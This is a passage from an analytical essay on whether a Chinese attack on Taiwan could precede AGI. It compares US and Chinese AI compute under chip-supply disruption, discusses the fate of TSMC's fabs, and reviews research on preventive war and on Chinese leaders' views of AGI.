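A crash alone would not give China the lead. It would stop American companies from building new data centres, but stronger companies or the government could buy the existing ones cheaply. China would also lose its biggest customers. One reader points out that if the war ended trade between the US and China, the economic crisis could severely slow AI in both countries. Large-scale cyberattacks, or electromagnetic pulse weapons that destroy power grids, would delay AI further.

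Readers also discussed what would happen if Taiwan formally declared independence. Some thought China would attack at once, even if its forces were not ready, because accepting the declaration would undermine the Chinese government's legitimacy. Politicians in Taipei would then have more influence over when the war began than anyone at an AI company.

### A planned invasion that AI brings forward

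"Arms race" is the only one of the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, that includes an attack on Taiwan. American intelligence learns by mid-2026 that China is preparing to invade in 2029. The United States then starts a secret government AI project, and China merges its AI companies into a state consortium. China can no longer buy Taiwan's advanced chips, so an invasion or blockade that would cut off the American supply becomes more attractive to Beijing.

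By 2028 China's leaders fear that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029. In July they propose that both countries pause military AI, and link the offer to what China will do in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because it could not verify China's compliance. China acts a month later, and the story splits into two endings.

- **Hot war:** Chinese troops land, and missiles hit American bases in Japan and the Philippines. Taiwan's main chip factories go up in flames. Both sides have largely automated their command systems, which retaliate within seconds. As the war turns against China, it strikes several American data centres. The United States strikes data centres in China and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. The ending stops there.
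- **Multipolar world:** Chinese ships encircle Taiwan, and the United States gives them 72 hours to leave. China threatens nuclear escalation unless Washington halts its secret AI projects. The United States makes concessions, and both countries pause some military AI. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories, and governments sharply restrict commercial AI as well.

In the Centre for Future Generations scenario, China is already planning a war for 2029, and AI brings it forward to 2028. This is a useful correction to the forum debate, where people tend to ask whether a war would be about AI or about something else. Beijing could want the island for political reasons and still choose the date because of AI.

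### How much time is left for a war to come first

The forum post's argument weakened within months. AI Futures Project reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved about as far. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

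The sooner superintelligence arrives, the less likely it is that a war over Taiwan comes first. Suppose the chance of a war is 5% a year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one war before superintelligence is then 34% if superintelligence arrives in 2034, eight years from now, and 14% if it arrives in three years. If American intelligence agencies are right that China does not plan to invade in 2027, a planned invasion would come in 2028 at the earliest, when AI may already be doing much of the research.

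A war over Taiwan could still come before AGI. Automated coding is a milestone on the way to AGI, and nobody knows how long the remaining steps will take. The arrival date of automated coding is also uncertain. One of the three forecasters behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that China has more than eight years to act before one arrives. A crisis could also begin unplanned, because each Chinese military operation around Taiwan brings some risk of a collision. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, lists a record day of Chinese military activity around the island and four joint combat readiness patrols in a single month.

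AI Futures Project now explains that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This partly meets the forum author's request, since readers can see that the dates don't account for outside interference such as a war. But the group still gives no odds of a war, so readers who want to estimate when AGI will arrive have to factor in that risk themselves.

The forum post also predicted that a war might begin before either government took AGI seriously. This could still be true of China's government. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign that the Communist Party has combined the country's AI projects, as it does by mid-2026 in *AI 2027*, and Lawfare calls it debatable whether Xi believes AGI is imminent. But AI was at the top of the agenda when he met Trump in September 2026. Negotiators on both sides of a crisis now would know that chips matter for more than trade,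 so the United States is less likely to give away chip technology without realising its importance.

Even a war with purely political causes could now overlap with an intelligence explosion. If China attacked in 2028 because of an election in Taiwan, American leaders would still have to consider whether China's real aim was to stop American AI companies, and they might respond as if it were.

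## Who would lose more computing power if Taiwan's factories stopped

If China attacked Taiwan, American leaders would have to judge how badly losing Taiwan's factories would hurt American AI companies, and whether it would hurt Chinese companies less. That depends on each country's stock of compute, which is the chips already installed in its data centres, and its flow, which is the new chips it adds each year. A blockade would stop the flow but leave the stock running, so no AI company would lose compute on the first day.

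The flow of new chips matters because compute grows so fast. If a country's total multiplies by 2.25 every year, more than half of its compute is always less than a year old. At that rate, today's chips would make up less than a tenth of the total in three years, so a lead in installed chips soon matters little unless new deliveries maintain it. During a long stoppage, installed chips would remain important, and the United States has far more of them than China.

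### A worked example

This example uses the shares of AI compute that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for August 2027. If the world total is 100 units, the United States has 70 and China 10. The example also assumes that the total grows 2.25-fold a year, a rate that Dean (2025) worked out for *AI 2027* in *Compute Forecast* by combining a yearly 1.35-fold improvement in chips with a 1.65-fold rise in the number produced.

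If TSMC stopped for a year, the United States might still add about 20% of the compute it otherwise would have, since TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in the story. China might still add about 53%, which is Huawei's share of China's new compute in the story's figures for mid-2026.

| | Start | After a normal year | After a year without TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 157.5 | 87.5 |
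| China | 10 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| Ratio | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | about 5.2 to 1 |

Under these assumptions, which are only illustrative, the United States ends the year with 44% less compute than it expected and China with 26% less. The hawks in *AI 2027* are therefore right that a stoppage would hurt America more. But the United States would still have five times as much compute as China, so a war would be a poor way for China to win the race.

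A longer stoppage could change that, depending on how quickly each country built up its own production. In the next table, China's annual output doubles every year after the first, while American output either stays flat or also doubles.

| Years since the cut-off | China, output doubling | US, output flat | US, output doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 105 | 122.5 |
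| 3 | 56.7 | 122.5 | 192.5 |
| 4 | 110 | 140 | 332.5 |
| 5 | 216.7 | 157.5 | 612.5 |

If American output stays flat, China passes the United States in total computing power in the fifth year. China makes more new chips than the United States in the third year, but needs two more years to make up for the larger American stock. If both countries double their output every year, China never catches up, and the American lead settles at about 2.6 to 1. Five years of flat American output is hard to believe, since the government would presumably spend almost anything to rebuild production. Doubling every year would also be hard for a country that had just lost its main supplier.

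The result also depends on how fast compute would have grown without the attack. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a year without TSMC would leave the United States ahead by about 4.6 to 1. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, another AI scenario, projects that growth will slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031 because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. At 1.25, the same stoppage would leave the United States ahead by 6.5 to 1. An attack on the fabs does the most damage when the industry is expanding quickly, as it is now, because more of everyone's compute would have come from the lost deliveries.

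### A forum simulation

A forum user tried to answer the same question in 2025 with a short computer simulation, also based on *AI 2027*. It models the two leading companies instead of the two countries. In May 2025, OpenBrain can perform 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent 7.2 × 10²⁵, about a ninth as many. OpenBrain's compute grows by a factor of 3.4 each year and DeepCent's by a factor of five, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031.

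An invasion then destroys Taiwan's chip industry, in either March or November 2026. The flow of new chips to American companies falls by a factor N, which the author puts between 12 and 18. The US government also gives OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. After the invasion, OpenBrain's compute is

C(t) = 2.5 × C₀ × [gᵀ + (gᵗ − gᵀ) / N]

Here C₀ is OpenBrain's compute in May 2025 and g is its yearly growth factor, about 3.4. The invasion happens at T and the current date is t, both in years since May 2025. The term gᵀ represents the chips installed before the invasion, and the fraction represents the reduced flow of chips since then. DeepCent pools China's chips in May 2026, which also multiplies its compute by 2.5. Its compute then keeps growing fivefold each year.

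The author models the effect of compute on progress in two ways. In the first, the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, so a company needs four times the chips to move twice as fast. This follows an assumption in *AI 2027* that about half of past progress came from better algorithms. In the second, speed rises in direct proportion to compute, as it might once AI systems do the research. China also steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in January 2027, which brings China's accumulated progress up to OpenBrain's.

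| Invasion | Speed of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Square root of compute | American lead shrinks to three months |
| November 2026 | Square root of compute | American lead shrinks to eight months |
| March 2026 | Proportional to compute | Companies draw level after 37 months, in mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Proportional to compute | Companies draw level after about 41 months, in late 2028 |

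If the US government did not pool its companies' chips after a November invasion, DeepCent would catch up after 33 months. The author concludes that an invasion would make the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* impossible or very unlikely, because OpenBrain would no longer have time to stop and make its AI safe. In the square-root version, the author finds that America would keep its lead if not for the theft.

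The simulation's weakest part is its treatment of China. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold every year after the invasion, as if none of its chips came from Taiwan. That rate is doubtful even in peacetime. Dean projects that China's share of the world's compute will stay at about 12%, so China's total would grow about as fast as the world's, 2.25 times a year. DeepCent can grow faster by taking over other Chinese companies' chips, but only until it has all of them, and the simulation already merges them in 2026.

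If DeepCent's compute grew only 3.4 times a year, with everything else in the November version unchanged and progress proportional to compute, it would catch up in about mid-2030 instead of the second half of 2028. The author also favors the United States in one respect by assuming that the small American flow that survives the invasion keeps growing 3.4 times a year, which would require new factories to open very quickly.

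Both invasion dates have passed without an invasion, but the simulation still shows that pooling could make up for much of a lost year. A 2.5-fold increase from other companies' chips exceeds the 2.25-fold growth the whole industry would have had, although pooling works only once. It would also be fairly easy to organise in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

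### Chinese and American compute in 2026

The shares of 70% and 10% are close to real-world estimates. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The absolute amount in China is less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much AI Chinese companies appear to run. The author's colleague counted chips from the supply side and got nearly the same number. Neither saw the other's result until both had finished, though the author admits that both could have made errors that happen to match. *AI 2027* put China at 3 million by mid-2026.

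China's output of AI computing power is much smaller than America's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia ships as much computing power in six or seven weeks as China has in total.

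*AI 2027* was also close on Huawei's output, which it put at 800,000 H100-equivalents a year, but its estimate for other chipmakers was far too low. Dean forecast that the whole world would produce 25 million in 2026. Nvidia alone will nearly reach that, and Google, Amazon and AMD will add more.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because their software is less mature. Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips together, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts AI chip deliveries from all Chinese companies, including Huawei, at 1.65 million, apparently in 2025. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in that year. The true Chinese total could therefore be well above 880,000 H100-equivalents, although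 many of these chips may be weak.

Huawei's chips also depend more on foreign parts than the example assumes. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls TSMC's supply of chips to China a massive failure of export controls and attributes it to the company's lack of basic due diligence. Huawei stockpiled foreign dies and memory in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

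High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic die, is now Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips for 2026 by the memory they use:

- 750,000 of the 950PR use a slower kind of memory that the Chinese company CXMT can make in quantity.
- 430,000 of the older 910C use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.
- 240,000 of the 950DT use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 80,000 use smuggled memory.

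About 990,000 of these chips have Chinese memory. If each is worth half an H100, as Epoch AI's comparison suggests, they come to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. That figure is a better guide than 880,000 to what Huawei could make if other countries cut China off in response to an attack on Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

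### The Taiwanese chips China already uses

China would lose more than the Chinese hawks in *AI 2027* seem to expect, because much of its compute comes from TSMC by indirect routes. Smuggling is the largest of these routes that anyone has measured. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. Trade data give the estimate some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

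Smuggled chips in Chinese data centres would keep working after an attack, but replacements would become scarce and expensive. Smugglers might still buy used chips in third countries, but they would compete with American companies that had lost their supplier.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s. By Dean's figures, a B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so this deal gave Tencent the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s. Some Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

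Rented chips are part of the stock, so a blockade would not stop them. But they are abroad, and Washington can pressure the companies that own them, as the Commerce Department's November rule has already started to do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service without risking future export restrictions.

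Licensed sales matter least. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls Nvidia's H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China, but few reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth, which is 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so the sales added about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of China's stock. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

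Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It estimates that if Washington cracked down on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the American advantage in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, leaving Chinese firms with about half as much compute.

An attack on Taiwan would almost certainly bring such a crackdown, and the part covering rented compute could take effect within days. China's compute could then fall while American companies were still running all of theirs. The worked example leaves out this loss, which could easily outweigh the advantage China gains in the example during the first year. Providers in Japan or Malaysia might refuse to break their contracts, but Japan at least would be unlikely to side with Beijing in a war so close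 to its territory.

### What the United States could make without Taiwan

The example understates the United States' loss too, because American companies buy far more than 80% of their AI chips from TSMC. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025) puts TSMC's share of wafer fabrication at close to 99% for the ten largest companies' custom AI server chips, the kind Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia and AMD also depend on TSMC. Any American supply that survived would therefore have to come mostly from TSMC's factories outside Taiwan.

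Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But these pledges don't directly produce finished processors, and if Taiwan's factories stopped, dies made in Arizona would be useless without packaging lines outside Taiwan.

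Packaging may be easier to replace than fabs. Dean cites reports that TSMC expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, much faster than anyone could build fabs. TSMC did this in peacetime, with experienced staff and suppliers nearby. If it could do something similar in America with engineers from Taiwan, the Arizona fabs might supply AI companies again within a year or two.

The government could also direct the remaining fabs to make fewer phone chips and more AI chips. Dean estimated that AI used at most 3% of TSMC's output of 5- and 3-nanometre wafers in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. The spare capacity has shrunk faster than he expected, as the current shortage of 3-nanometre wafers shows. But during a war, AI chips would presumably take priority over Apple's orders.

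Memory would be less of a problem for the United States than for China. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it in South Korea, and Micron is American, though it also has factories in Taiwan. In peacetime, chips for China and chips for America need the same supply. IFP, an American think tank, warns that when supply is tight, making Nvidia's older Hopper chips for China means making fewer Blackwells for the United States and its allies. If Taiwan's packaging lines stopped, the Korean companies would have surplus memory. Huawei would be eager to buy it, and smuggling might rise unless South Korea policed its exports closely.

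The rest of a data centre also depends on Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, AMD's newest AI system relies on the packaging companies ASE and Siliconware and the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. Some of these companies have plants elsewhere. American chipmakers also depend on China. More than 5% of their equipment and materials comes from there, and China has about 90% of the rare earths needed for making chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In a war, Beijing could stop these exports and slow the Arizona fabs that were supposed to replace Taiwan's.

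It is therefore safer to assume that the United States would get almost no new AI chips for the first year.

### The example with 2026 figures

Suppose China starts with 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the United States with about 20 million, in line with Epoch AI's shares. Suppose also that the United States gets no new chips and China gets only those Huawei makes. If China adds 880,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, the American advantage falls from about 7:1 to 5.4:1, or to 6.1:1 if China adds 500,000.

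China would then need years to catch up, even if the United States got no more chips. If Chinese output started at 880,000 and doubled every year, China's total would pass 20 million in the fifth year, or in the fourth if other Chinese chipmakers together added as much as Huawei does. Starting from 500,000, it would pass 20 million in the sixth. China would catch up somewhat sooner as American chips broke and could not be replaced, and later if American supply recovered at all.

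Under all the estimates above, a blockade that lasts less than a year cannot put China ahead by itself. It could still slow American progress considerably, which might be enough for Beijing if Chinese companies were only a few months behind and kept up through better algorithms or theft. These estimates also compare countries, but an intelligence explosion would probably take place inside one or two companies. A Chinese project with all of China's chips might face an American company with a quarter of America's, and the gap between them would be much smaller than 7 to 1 until Washington pooled American compute.

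China could reduce the gap about as much through trade. In Rhodium Group's scenario of a more transactional American policy, Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, and the gap falls from 7 to 1 in 2027 to 3 to 1 by 2030 if China succeeds in expanding its own production, or 5 to 1 if it doesn't. With strict controls and slow growth in Chinese production, the gap could instead reach 17 to 1. In terms of chips alone, war looks like a bad option for China in either case, but less so under strict controls.

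Outside AI, China might lose more than the United States. Using tables of what each industry buys from the others, Epoch AI estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the American economy. China assembles much of the world's electronics, and its factories need Taiwan's ordinary chips as well as the advanced ones. Insurance Journal (2026) puts the worldwide output of industries that use chips directly at almost $6 trillion. To deprive American AI companies of processors, China would have to accept losses in its own production of phones, cars and machinery.

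### Capturing the fabs

All these calculations treat the stoppage as a fixed number of years, but its length would depend on what happened to the factories and their workers. After a blockade, production would recover gradually, because an advanced chip takes months to make and any power failure would have ruined the wafers in progress.

If China invaded Taiwan, it might run the fabs itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that China could erase America's best hope of keeping its AI edge by taking the island. The "silicon shield" is the older idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. Their argument holds even if China doesn't get a single working fab, because American companies would lose TSMC either way.

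Most writers doubt that China could keep the fabs running, because the machines, spare parts, specialty chemicals and design software come largely from the United States, Japan and Europe. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the American sphere of influence for this reason. The dependence is clearest for EUV machines, which only ASML makes and which need constant maintenance. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

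Even a small output from captured fabs would be worthwhile for China, though. Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. If China could run Taiwan's AI chip lines at a tenth of their former output, it would get about 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, based on Nvidia's 2026 figures, which is more than twice what Huawei makes. Sceptics therefore have to show that captured fabs would produce almost nothing, not just that they would run badly.

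A shortage of memory is the better reason to doubt that China would gain much from capturing TSMC's fabs. Huawei already struggles to find enough high-bandwidth memory for its logic dies, and the fabs would only give it more dies. South Korea would presumably refuse to sell it memory after an invasion. This could change by about 2028, when Epoch AI expects CXMT's growing output to ease the shortage and the weakness of Huawei's chips to become the larger constraint. Captured fabs would then be more useful to China than they would be today.

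China would also need TSMC's engineers to cooperate, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* doubts that they would. Some might work under threat or for money, especially those with families on the island. But a fab depends on thousands of small adjustments that its staff make every day, and an unwilling engineer can make them badly without anyone being able to prove it.

Beijing's policy suggests that it does not count on having Taiwan's factories. Chinese regulators have considered barring Chinese companies from using TSMC, which the Council on Foreign Relations argues would make little sense if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chips. The proposal is also consistent with preparing for a war in which the factories stop producing for everyone.

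### Disabling or destroying them

Press reports in 2024 said ASML could remotely switch off its EUV machines at TSMC if China invaded. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the shut-off would work or how long an occupier would need to undo it. Even without a shut-off, the machines would fail without parts and service from ASML, though perhaps only after months in which the occupier could make chips from the supplies on hand.

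*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could deter the next war over Taiwan where aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons might not. This could work if Beijing wanted the factories or needed their chips, but not if it wanted to deprive American companies of them.

Deliberately destroying the factories has the same weakness and would do more damage. Supporters want Beijing to know in advance that it would capture only ruined factories, and they worry that a remote shut-off might be reversible. Taiwan could leave the destruction to TSMC's own engineers, as in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, or to American forces, which would put the United States in the awkward position of bombing a partner's most valuable industry.

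Taiwan's government has strong reasons to refuse to destroy its own chip factories. Its people would have to live with the result whoever won, and the factories are one of the main reasons for other countries to defend the island. If Beijing believed that the United States planned to destroy them, it could tell the Taiwanese that Washington cared only about the chips. The threat to destroy the factories also deters less than its supporters hope, because Taiwan would probably not carry it out.

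Evacuating key engineers would be less drastic, and it would keep their knowledge away from China and help American and Japanese fabs expand. But it would be hard to time. An evacuation before an attack could cause panic and convince Beijing that Taiwan had given up, while one during a blockade would have to get past Chinese forces by air or sea. Many engineers might also refuse to leave their relatives behind.

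The choice between disabling and destroying the fabs also affects how long the American chip shortage lasts. Disabled machines could start again after a ceasefire or a Chinese withdrawal, perhaps within months. If the machines were destroyed, American companies would have to wait for replacements from ASML, which makes few EUV machines a year and would have orders from every country trying to build fabs. In the worked example, China overtakes the United States only when the American shortage lasts more than four years. Destroying the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands would make a shortage that long more likely.

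## Whether fear of losing the AGI race would move Beijing to act

Stopping TSMC's factories would slow American AI companies, but China would need years to overtake them, if it ever did. Beijing would have to consider the slowdown worth risking a war with the United States. The narratives mostly explain such a decision by Chinese leaders' fear that the United States is about to win the race to AGI, an outcome they believe they cannot accept.

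### Why a state might prefer to fight now

Wars are destructive, so two governments can usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. This is harder when one is about to become much stronger, because it could later break any terms it offers now, and its rival knows this. If the rival expects to lose enough, it may do better by attacking while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both governments understand the situation perfectly.

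Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Countries normally trust a government less after it breaks a promise, but losing that trust would hardly matter to a government with overwhelming power. A government could therefore act restrained until it had that power and then do as it liked. American intentions could also change, because a president who meant the promise would eventually leave office, or might find dominance more tempting once it was within reach.

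Patell and Guest still think such promises could help, because Beijing is unlikely to be certain that it faces destruction. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain one first, or that an American government would use it that way. It may also expect to catch up later. So even a promise that Beijing only partly believed could be enough to prevent an attack.

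For fear of AGI to cause an attack on Taiwan, Beijing would have to believe three things:

- AGI is near, and the country that gets it first will have a decisive advantage.
- An attack on Taiwan would slow the United States enough to matter.
- Cheaper methods, such as theft, sabotage or negotiation, have failed.

A simple inequality shows how these beliefs combine. An attack makes sense for Beijing if

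q × s × L > C

Here L is what China would lose if the United States gained a decisive advantage and used it, and q is the probability Beijing assigns to this outcome. The variable s is the share of the danger that an attack would remove, beyond what could be removed by methods less harmful to China. C is what China would lose by attacking, minus whatever it would gain from controlling the island.

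Nobody knows the real values, but suppose for illustration that L is 100, q is 20% and s is 25%. The attack is then worth 5 to Beijing, far less than the 30 it might lose in a war. Raising q to 80% makes the attack worth 20, which is still less than 30. A Chinese leader could therefore be nearly certain of the American threat and still not attack, because shutting the fabs would remove so little of it. But if Beijing already wanted Taiwan so much that its net loss from a war was only 4, even a modest fear of AGI could lead it to attack.

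### RAND's research on preventive attack

RAND has studied the question most directly. In May 2025, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies that framework to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

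*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) lists the framework's four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses the attacker would suffer, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if these would arrive quickly and last. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind then has time to catch up.

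RAND also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI has seen what it can do and may have new weapons, while a country without it would have to risk a war based on a forecast. In most of the narratives the United States gets AGI first, so Washington would be the more likely attacker, and its targets would be Chinese data centres, as in the Pentagon's plans in *AI 2027*. This makes the war less likely to start in Taiwan.

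Other writers put the risk higher. Patell and Guest place RAND's researchers at the low end of the debate and Hendrycks, lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, at the high end. Part of the difference may come from timelines. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), does not expect AGI before the 2030s. He expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years after that to absorb it. AI Futures Project forecasts a much faster timeline. If it is right, RAND's findings are less reassuring.

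### What Chinese leaders appear to believe about AGI

The best single guide to Beijing's priorities is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. AGI appears in part of one sentence, after a list of technologies such as AI agents and robots, where the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It interprets the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced today's methods are the only route.

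Even this reading may be too strong. One objection to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* was that the same Chinese term has appeared in official AI plans since 2017, and that "general-purpose AI" may be a better translation. A government could want general-purpose AI without expecting machines that match people at nearly everything.

The plan gives far more weight to getting companies and public services to use AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that much of the plan's wording repeats the AI+ Initiative, the government's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy, and concludes that Beijing still focuses on near-term applications. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reaches much the same view. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a 2026 commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls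 the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

Researchers who read the plan also noticed its confidence. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers were still worried about falling too far behind the United States. A government launches a preventive attack only if it expects to decline, so this confidence, if sincere, is evidence that Beijing would not launch one.

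The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that Beijing treats AGI and wide adoption as goals that support each other, rather than being interested mainly in applications. It cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and the AI+ programme, which ties the most advanced models to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Some Chinese executives go further than their government. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, has said that the industry regards AGI as a certainty and that AI will go on to superintelligence.

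Official language has also changed recently. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers think it may reflect only the journal's own view.

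The *Qiushi* article shows a fear that AI will escape human control, which is different from a fear that the United States will control it. The first fear gives a leader reason to seek an agreement with Washington, as the General Secretary does in *AI 2027* in November 2027, but only the second gives him much reason to attack. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which is what would give one country lasting dominance.

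Xi Jinping's public statements fit the cooperative reading. According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. This is weak evidence, because a leader who was secretly alarmed would probably say the same thing to a rival he hoped to slow down.

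The Chinese evidence supports only some of the narratives' assumptions. Beijing considers AI very important and has begun to discuss AGI, but there is little public sign that it thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, or that it expects this to happen soon.

### Whether losing the race would threaten China's survival

Beijing might accept that AGI is coming and still not fear for its survival, because China has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not remove this protection. To disarm China, the United States would have to find and destroy nearly all of China's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. China could respond with decoys, random movements, disconnected computer systems and other ways of delivering warheads. A perfect missile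 defence would face similar obstacles.

If Fearon is right, even a far richer United States could not safely invade China, so Beijing would lose wealth and influence by losing the race but would survive. L in the inequality above would then be much smaller. Aschenbrenner expects the opposite because he thinks superintelligence would find the submarines and shoot down the missiles. We may not know who is right until the technology exists, and Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe. A Chinese leader who merely feared that Aschenbrenner was right could still consider an attack.

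### Whether an attack would help, and what else China could try

Nuclear weapons also make a preventive attack more dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and doubt that a state could be sure of eliminating a rival's AI programme. An attack on Taiwan would only give China more time, which would help most if Chinese companies were already close behind.

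If China is close behind the United States, its less drastic options are working. Mueller suggests that Beijing may prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, learning what it could from them, partly by spying, and expecting to put the technology to better use. This plan would require American research to continue, so attacking it would be counterproductive. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

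China also has economic leverage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe its export controls on rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that it is increasingly willing to escalate in response to American technology restrictions. They warn that this leverage may shrink, which would remove one alternative to force.

Negotiation is also still possible. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to work on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs. China's account of the meeting gives few details, so the agreement may have little substance. But if Beijing still hopes to limit American AI by agreement, it has a strong reason not to start a war that would end the talks.

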